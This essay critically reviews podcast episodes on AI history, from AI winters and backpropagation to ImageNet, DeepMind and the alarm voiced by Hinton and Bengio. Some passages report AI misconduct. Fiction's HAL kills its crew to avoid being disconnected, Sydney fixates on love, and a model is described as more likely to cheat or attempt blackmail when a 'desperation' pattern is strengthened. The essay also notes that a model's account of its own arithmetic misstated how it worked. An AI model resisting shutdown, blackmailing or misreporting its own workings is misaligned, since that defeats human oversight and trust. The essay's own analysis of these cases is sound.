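The American military changed its rules at about the same time. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Department of Defense to fund only research with a direct relation to a military function, which ended Licklider's practice of backing people and leaving them alone. DARPA began to ask for results, and the laboratories had few to offer. (Neural networks had their own setback in 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical criticism of them.)

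AI research recovered when researchers promised less. Expert systems needed knowledge of only one narrow trade, which limited the possibilities they had to consider. The most famous, XCON, checked customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation from 1980 and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms wanted expert systems too, and start-ups sold them computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

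Governments also returned to AI, again because of a foreign rival. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and converse. Feigenbaum, who had assessed the Soviets two decades earlier, warned Americans about the project in a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck. DARPA responded in 1983 with a programme that would cost about $1 billion over ten years.

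The phrase "AI winter" comes from this boom. At a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, Minsky and Roger Schank, who had both lived through the cuts of the 1970s, warned that business was far too enthusiastic about AI and that another collapse would follow. It came three years later. Ordinary workstations had become powerful enough to replace Lisp machines at a much lower price, and the Lisp machine market, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared within a year or so. Expert systems were also costly to maintain. XCON grew to thousands of rules, which engineers had to keep rewriting as the products changed. In 1987 DARPA's new head of computing research cut its AI budget sharply, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

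The series merges these two episodes into one winter caused by programs that did not work, so it misses that a winter can also follow technology that works. XCON worked, and customers paid for it, but investors had still put in more than the market could return. The 1980s also test the race argument better than Sputnik does, because American officials spent heavily to keep up with a Japanese project that failed on its own.

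### HAL and the uses of fiction

Mills says the idea of AI moved further into the mainstream during the winter, largely because of Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The timing is a little off, since the film came out in 1968, when American laboratories still had plenty of money. In the film, HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship, decides the astronauts endanger the mission, kills the hibernating crew and locks their captain outside. Mills stresses that HAL acts without rage or malice and is carrying out the values it was programmed with.

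In this respect HAL resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but the film also gives HAL a second motive. HAL tells the captain that it knows the astronauts plan to disconnect it, and says it cannot allow this. The two motives fit together, since a computer that has been switched off can't complete a mission. In the novel of the same name by Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick, HAL instead breaks down because it was built to report the truth but ordered to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew.

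According to Mills, Kubrick asked Minsky and his MIT colleagues how such a computer might look and function, and asked Good how it might become dangerous. Minsky's role is well documented, and the episode includes his recollection that Kubrick "would not tell me anything about the plot". Good did advise on the film, but the episode has no recording of him discussing it, and Mills's narration is the only source for the claim that HAL's motive came from him.

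The guests disagree about how such films have affected the debate. Harris complains that they make the danger fun. He says nobody enjoys thinking about flesh-eating bacteria, but people watch *Ex Machina* for pleasure and don't picture their children dying. Murphy objects that the fear of AI is "literally grounded primarily in fiction" and is much less technical than it is made out to be.

Murphy has some evidence on his side. Turing cited *Erewhon*, and Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*. But Wiener used these stories to illustrate a point he had drawn from Samuel's checkers program, and he and Good both published before *2001* came out. The argument about badly chosen goals also isn't weaker because storytellers thought of it too. To refute it, Murphy would need to show which step fails. Harris's complaint is about psychology, and the only evidence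 for it in the series is his own impression.

Hanson thinks fiction gives people images to attach to the word "robot" but also lets serious people dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. Darrach had that reaction in 1970 when, after reporting Minsky's forecast, he admitted to the nervous smile of someone "taken in by a clever piece of science fiction". Hanson adds that decades of stories built up excitement as well as fear, that ChatGPT released both, and that this is a substantial part of why trillions of dollars are now going into AI. The last claim is the hardest to believe as it stands. Stories may explain why investors paid attention so quickly, but products that people pay for would attract capital anyway.

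### Overhyped, then underhyped?

The episode ends with Tegmark saying that AI was "chronically overhyped" from the 1950s until about 2021 and has been underhyped since, because progress has come faster than experts expected. He says almost all his colleagues had thought that something as good as ChatGPT was decades away.

The first half fits Simon, Minsky and the expert-systems boom, but it is a poor fit for the years after 1987, when many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it put off the people who paid them. The second half has better support. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the next year's survey, the date was 2047. Tegmark's remark about his colleagues is probably exaggerated, though, since OpenAI's GPT-3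 was already writing fluent paragraphs in 2020.

Whether AI is underhyped also depends on whose expectations one has in mind, and forecasters still disagree widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. The group gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Later that month, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. If Erdil is right, the AI Futures Project is repeating Minsky's mistake. But even Erdil's date is earlier than the one Grace's researchers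 gave in 2023.

On 20 February 2026 Longview released "The AI Skeptics", in which three guests reject the terms of this argument for different reasons. Ed Zitron, who writes a technology newsletter, considers the industry a con. A hostile commentary, Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, quotes him as saying that we are "at the limits of what these things can do". He was wrong about that, because models have improved greatly since February, especially in mathematics and programming. His separate financial objection is stronger. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he grants that language models do somewhat interesting things but says they cost five to ten times what they earn, and XCON's history shows that a useful technology can still ruin its investors.

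Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that large language models cannot reach AGI without new ideas. His claim has become hard to test because developers keep adding things to the models, such as search, outside tools and long training by trial and error, and there is no agreement on which additions would count as new ideas.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to have powerful but slow effects. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) quotes him and Sayash Kapoor comparing AI to electricity. They reject both utopian and dystopian views that treat it like a separate species. In his slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it and from their spread through society. He points out that testing a model does not show whether the products are useful. Hospitals and law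 firms have to change how they work before they gain much from a new tool, and that can take decades.

Tegmark and Narayanan could both be right, since Tegmark is talking about what the models can do and Narayanan about how fast institutions adopt them. They disagree about whether the pace of adoption limits what the models can do. An AI company that uses its own models to do AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt them, and the AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that this is already speeding up the work at one laboratory. Narayanan's argument would apply to AI research too if it depends on things that better software can't speed up, such as building data centres or running long experiments.

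## How did neural networks go from rejection to dominance?

### The machines that won their games

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two of the best players ever to appear on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The Last Invention episode *Playing the Wrong Game* (2025) starts with these victories because so little followed from them. The makers say this was because IBM had engineered each machine for a single contest, while a few outsiders, above all Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were trying to build machines that learned.

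This fits Deep Blue well. It looked at its possible moves, the replies to them and so on, usually about twelve moves ahead counting both sides. It scored the position at the end of each line by adding up features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king, with weights that IBM's team had mostly set by hand. Then it worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose the best move, and dropped any line that had already turned out worse than an alternative. Special chips let it examine up to 200 million positions a second. Bengio is right that people don't play like this. The episode makes too much of Deep Blue's chess books, since it had a library of openings and endings but had to calculate its moves in the middle of the game.

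Watson fits less well. It proposed many possible answers to each clue, scored the evidence for them with more than a hundred methods, and combined the scores using weights it had learned from old *Jeopardy!* questions. Watson did disappoint outside the studio. A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million on a Watson project and never used it to treat patients, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

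Other game programs don't fit the divide. Samuel's checkers program was learning from experience in the 1950s. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that taught itself backgammon. It estimated the chance of winning from each position, and after every move it adjusted its earlier estimate towards the later one. After 1.5 million games against itself, it came within one point of a former world champion over 40 games, and experts changed some of their opening moves after studying it. So IBM had a self-taught network that played at nearly championship level several years before Deep Blue won. But TD-Gammon didn't lead to much outside its game either, and similar attempts at chess and Go were disappointing, so learning was not enough by itself.

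### Turned away

Hinton began his graduate work on neural networks at Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, which the episode leaves out. They analysed the kind of network Frank Rosenblatt had championed, which had only one layer of adjustable weights. Rosenblatt had a rule for correcting the weights and a proof that it would find a solution whenever one existed. Minsky and Papert showed that no setting of the weights could solve some very simple tasks.

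One such task is deciding whether two on-off inputs are the same. The network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. When both inputs are off, the total is zero and the output should be yes. When only one is on, the output should be no, so each input alone must pull the total below the threshold. Both together pull it lower still, so the network outputs no when it should output yes.

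A middle layer solves the problem. One unit detects that both inputs are on, another that both are off, and the output unit turns on if either is active. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train one. Hinton told Galanos, who was recording the history of AI at Edinburgh, that Minsky and Papert had never proved that deeper networks had the same limits or couldn't be trained. They implied that nobody would find a method, and Hinton's fellow students took this as proof that the whole subject was nonsense. His supervisor had just given up neural networks for symbolic AI, and Hinton kept promising to do the same if he had no results in another six months.

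Bengio, who started graduate school in 1985, told Mohan (2024) in an interview that nobody else at his university was interested in neural networks. In the episode, he remembers rejected papers and students who feared that working on the subject would keep them from getting a job. Hinton recalls a colleague warning a promising student that working with Hinton would end the student's career.

Still, neural networks had more support than the episode suggests. Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, thought they were nonsense but was glad that Carnegie Mellon had hired one person to work on them, in case he was wrong. In the 1990s American banks read cheques with networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed at Bell Laboratories. Hinton did not always favour backpropagation, the method that won. He told Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field,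 that he took his name off a book about the method at the last minute because he thought it "a silly idea" and preferred another kind of network.

### What backpropagation does

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Suppose a network is a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, and should turn an input of 1 into an output of 10. The middle unit passes on 1 × 2 = 2, and the output is 2 × 3 = 6. A common measure of error is half the squared difference, which here is ½(6 − 10)² = 8.

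1. Start at the output. The error changes at a rate of 6 − 10 = −4 as the output rises, so a higher output would reduce it.
2. The second weight multiplies the middle unit's 2, so its rate is −4 × 2 = −8.
3. The first weight multiplies the input of 1 and acts on the output through the second weight, so its rate is −4 × 3 × 1 = −12.
4. Move each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises from 2 to 2.12 and the second from 3 to 3.08.

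The output is now 2.12 × 3.08 = 6.53, and the error has fallen from 8 to 6.02. A computer repeats this over many examples until the error stops falling. The rate at which the error changes with each weight is called a gradient, and a single backward pass gives the gradient of every weight in the network. Without it, a programmer would have to nudge each weight in turn and run the network again, which would take millions of runs per step for a large network.

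The episode calls backpropagation an old, largely forgotten method that Hinton and Bengio put to use. It was certainly old, since Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, had published the general technique in 1970. Paul Werbos developed it in his doctoral thesis at Harvard in 1974 and later applied it to neural networks, and LeCun and David Parker had each worked out versions by 1985. But Bengio was still a student in 1986, when Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published their famous paper in *Nature*. Hinton told Mitchell, "We didn't invent it," and claims only that they showed it could learn useful ways of representing things.

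Hinton's example was a network that learned facts about family trees, such as who was whose uncle. He trained it on 104 facts and tested it on 8. The network represented each person with six numbers, which came to encode features such as nationality, generation and branch of the family that nobody had programmed in. Hinton regards it as a tiny ancestor of today's language models, since it predicted the last item in a short sequence from the ones before.

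### The hiker who can't turn back

To explain why critics doubted that such networks could learn, the episode uses Hinton's image of a hiker who can only walk uphill. The hiker gets stuck on top of a small peak because every route to the higher peak nearby starts downhill. Mathematicians call the small peak a local optimum. The makers then say that backpropagation lets the hiker retrace his steps and start again.

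This is a mistake, because backpropagation measures the slope under the hiker's feet. At the top of a small peak, that slope is zero in every direction, so the hiker stays where he is.

Large networks train well anyway because bad peaks seem to be rare in them. A hiker can move in only two dimensions, but a network with 60 million weights can move in 60 million. A flat spot is a peak only if the ground falls away in all of them. If it rises in even one, the spot is more like a mountain pass, and the hiker can leave it by going up. Bengio and several colleagues published evidence for this in 2014. Large networks also have many settings of the weights that work about equally well, so the hiker needn't find the highest peak. And programmers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is slightly wrong at each step, which can jolt the hiker off a minor bump.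 Nobody has a complete theory of why this works as well as it does, but the critics had even less support for their view. Hinton complained to Galanos that they believed in the trap for years without ever checking whether real networks got caught in it.

Deep networks had a worse problem, which the episode doesn't mention. Most researchers used units with an S-shaped response, and each layer of these units multiplied the correction passing backwards by at most a quarter. Unless large weights made up for this, less than a millionth of the correction was left after ten layers, so the early layers hardly learned. Units that pass on any positive total unchanged largely removed the problem. Small changes like this, along with more data and faster computers, made a method from the 1980s work in 2012.

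### ImageNet

The data came from ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that online workers had sorted into categories. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li led its creation. From 2010, research groups competed each year to classify the photographs. The episode describes the competition but does not mention Li.

The episode also omits LeCun. According to Mitchell's interview with Hinton, LeCun realised that a neural network could win but couldn't persuade anyone in his laboratory to try. Hinton's student Ilya Sutskever also realised this. Hinton didn't much want to work on it himself, but he bought another student, Alex Krizhevsky, two Nvidia graphics chips, which Krizhevsky kept in his bedroom. Nvidia made the chips for video games, which, like neural networks, need many simple calculations at once. The episode never introduces Krizhevsky, although he wrote the code and the network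 is known as AlexNet after him.

In a 2012 paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a network with eight layers, about 650,000 units and 60 million weights. They trained it for five to six days on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The competition allowed five guesses for each photograph. Their entry, which averaged the guesses of several networks, missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The episode's "nearly in half" slightly overstates a cut of about 42 per cent, but nobody had seen an improvement like it in that competition.

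The makers are only half right when they say that the earlier entrants were all expert systems, which relied on people to write down the patterns, textures and shapes in a picture. Researchers did design the features by hand, such as a count of the edges running in each direction in each patch of the image. But a statistical program then learned from the labelled photographs which combinations of features meant "cat". AlexNet learned both the features and how to combine them. The 2012 contest was therefore between two kinds of machine learning rather than between machine learning and symbolic AI.

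Neural networks had already had some success before the 2012 ImageNet result. In 2009 two of Hinton's students slightly beat the best existing technology at the first stage of speech recognition, and in 2011 a Swiss team's network recognised German traffic signs more accurately than people did. Hinton told Mitchell that the big companies already knew neural networks worked for speech, so when they saw the ImageNet result they realised that the method was general. Later in 2012 he auctioned a small company, consisting of himself and two students, from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. Microsoft, Google, Baidu and DeepMind bid, and he stopped the bidding at $44 million because he wanted to work at Google.

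### DeepMind's Atari player

DeepMind was a young London company that Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer, had founded with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Its first famous result was a program that learned to play games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s console.

DeepMind gave the program only the picture on the screen, a list of the possible joystick moves and the score, though the episode says it gave the program no instructions, data or information at all. The score mattered because the program used it to measure success. Its network estimated how many points each move would eventually bring. Suppose it estimated 10 points for firing, and firing earned 5 and led to a screen from which it estimated 8 more. It would then raise its estimate for firing towards 13. TD-Gammon had used a similar method twenty years earlier, but DeepMind's network was deeper and worked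 directly from the pixels.

In the episode, Hassabis shows the program playing *Space Invaders* and says that after a night of training it is "better than any human can play". DeepMind claimed less in its papers. In 2013 the program beat an expert human player at three games out of seven, but its average score at *Space Invaders* was about a sixth of the expert's. In the 2015 *Nature* paper, DeepMind compared the program on 49 games with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. The program scored more than three quarters as much as the tester on 29 games and beat the tester on slightly fewer than half of the 49. It scored about a fifth higher than the tester at *Space Invaders*, but nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must follow a long route before earning any points. DeepMind didn't compare the program with the best players in the world.

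DeepMind also trained a new network from scratch for each game, so the one that mastered *Space Invaders* couldn't play *Pong*. In that respect, each network was as narrow as Deep Blue. But the result is worth taking seriously even without the exaggeration, because the engineers used the same method and settings for all 49 games, whereas IBM would have had to redesign Deep Blue for each one.

### From Google's purchase to ChatGPT

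The Last Invention's *Speedrun* (2025) treats Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 as the start of the AI race, and traces the race back to a meeting in 2012. Elon Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that his AI could follow Musk there. Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it, tried to buy it himself, and began to warn the public about AI when Google bought it instead. He then funded a non-profit laboratory that Sam Altman had proposed to counter Google, and it became OpenAI in 2015.

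Musk wanted OpenAI to build a game-playing AI to rival DeepMind's, especially after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He left in 2018 in a dispute over control. OpenAI then concentrated on language models, took money from Microsoft, scaled up to about 10,000 chips, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Mars story comes from the investor Peter Thiel, who retold it years later, so it is weak evidence of what Musk or Hassabis said. OpenAI's internal emails, which came out in a lawsuit, are better evidence that fear of Hassabis was a motive.

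### Power without understanding

In the episode, one of the two scientists says he would like to know how the systems work, but argues that people who stop insisting on this can build "much more powerful systems". It isn't certain which of them is speaking. A machine-generated summary of The Last Invention credits Hinton, but the podcast's makers credit Bengio with the point in the next episode.

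Engineers can follow every calculation in a network, but they lack a short account of what the calculations amount to. Hinton could give one for his family-tree network, with its six numbers per person, but nobody can do this for a network with a trillion weights. AlphaGo shows the difference. In its second game against Lee it played a move, number 37, that commentators took for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers could see that the program gave a human player about one chance in ten thousand of choosing that move, and that its search rated the move highly anyway. They couldn't give the kind of reason that a Go teacher would. (AlphaGo also combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, which was Deep Blue's speciality.)

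Keach Hagey suggests that the mystery of how neural networks work is a feature, since our own minds are mysterious too. Warner takes this to mean that it could be a sign of success. But it is weak evidence, because a network that has memorised random labels is just as hard to interpret as one that has learned something.

The public first encountered the problem when a chatbot declared its love to Kevin Roose. In Longview's transcript of episode 5, Roose explains that he had spent about two hours testing its limits. He had asked whether its name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and invited it to describe its "shadow self", a Jungian term for the hidden side of a person. So he had encouraged some of the strangeness, though not its refusal to drop the subject of love. He was most disturbed that Microsoft couldn't tell him why it had happened. The company soon limited the length of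 conversations, which helped. Engineers can often suppress a behaviour they don't understand, but only after somebody has noticed it.

Researchers have since made some progress on the mystery. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of its Claude models. When writing rhyming verse, the model chose the rhyme before it wrote the line. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Yet when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A chatbot's account of itself, including Sydney's confessions, is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside it. The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

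In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it was shifting from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to more practical goals. In April 2026 Anthropic reported patterns inside a later Claude model that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat or attempt blackmail. With such tools, Microsoft might have been able to tell Roose which patterns were active when Sydney declared its love. With a lot of work, researchers can now explain some of what some models do, but they can't yet rule out dangerous tendencies they didn't look for.

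### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

The main reason Hinton gives for his alarm is the advantage he sees in digital intelligence, rather than a lack of understanding. He used to think general intelligence was perhaps 50 years away. In early 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence is a better kind than ours, because many copies of a network can learn from different data and then pool the changes to their weights. He told Mitchell that a network with a trillion weights can share about a trillion bits at a time this way, while a person conveys perhaps a hundred bits in a sentence.

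This is a good argument that machines could come to know far more than any person, but it doesn't show that they would turn against people. To argue that, Hinton told Galanos that a machine that can set its own sub-goals will soon find that more control helps with almost any of them. This step is plausible, but it depends on the machine's goals and on how well people can limit it, and pooling weights doesn't settle either question. The episode also repeats the popular story that Hinton quit Google to warn the world, but he told Galanos that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to speak out.

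Bengio began to change his mind after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers already knew that larger networks with more data got steadily better at predicting the next word, but he told Mohan he hadn't expected this to lead to mastery of language for at least another ten years. In Longview's transcript, he says he then began to worry about the world his children and grandchild would live in. He had read papers on AI safety about ten years earlier but hadn't taken them seriously, which he attributes to motivated cognition, the habit of avoiding thoughts that make one's own work look bad.

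Bengio's explanation for the field's silence is more convincing than Bostrom's idea of an exhausted imagination, because Bengio is describing his own mistake and has little to gain from it. Admitting that mistake doesn't show that his current view is right. But he spent decades promoting AI and persuaded the Canadian government to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in it, so his warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest than the confidence of people who still sell AI.
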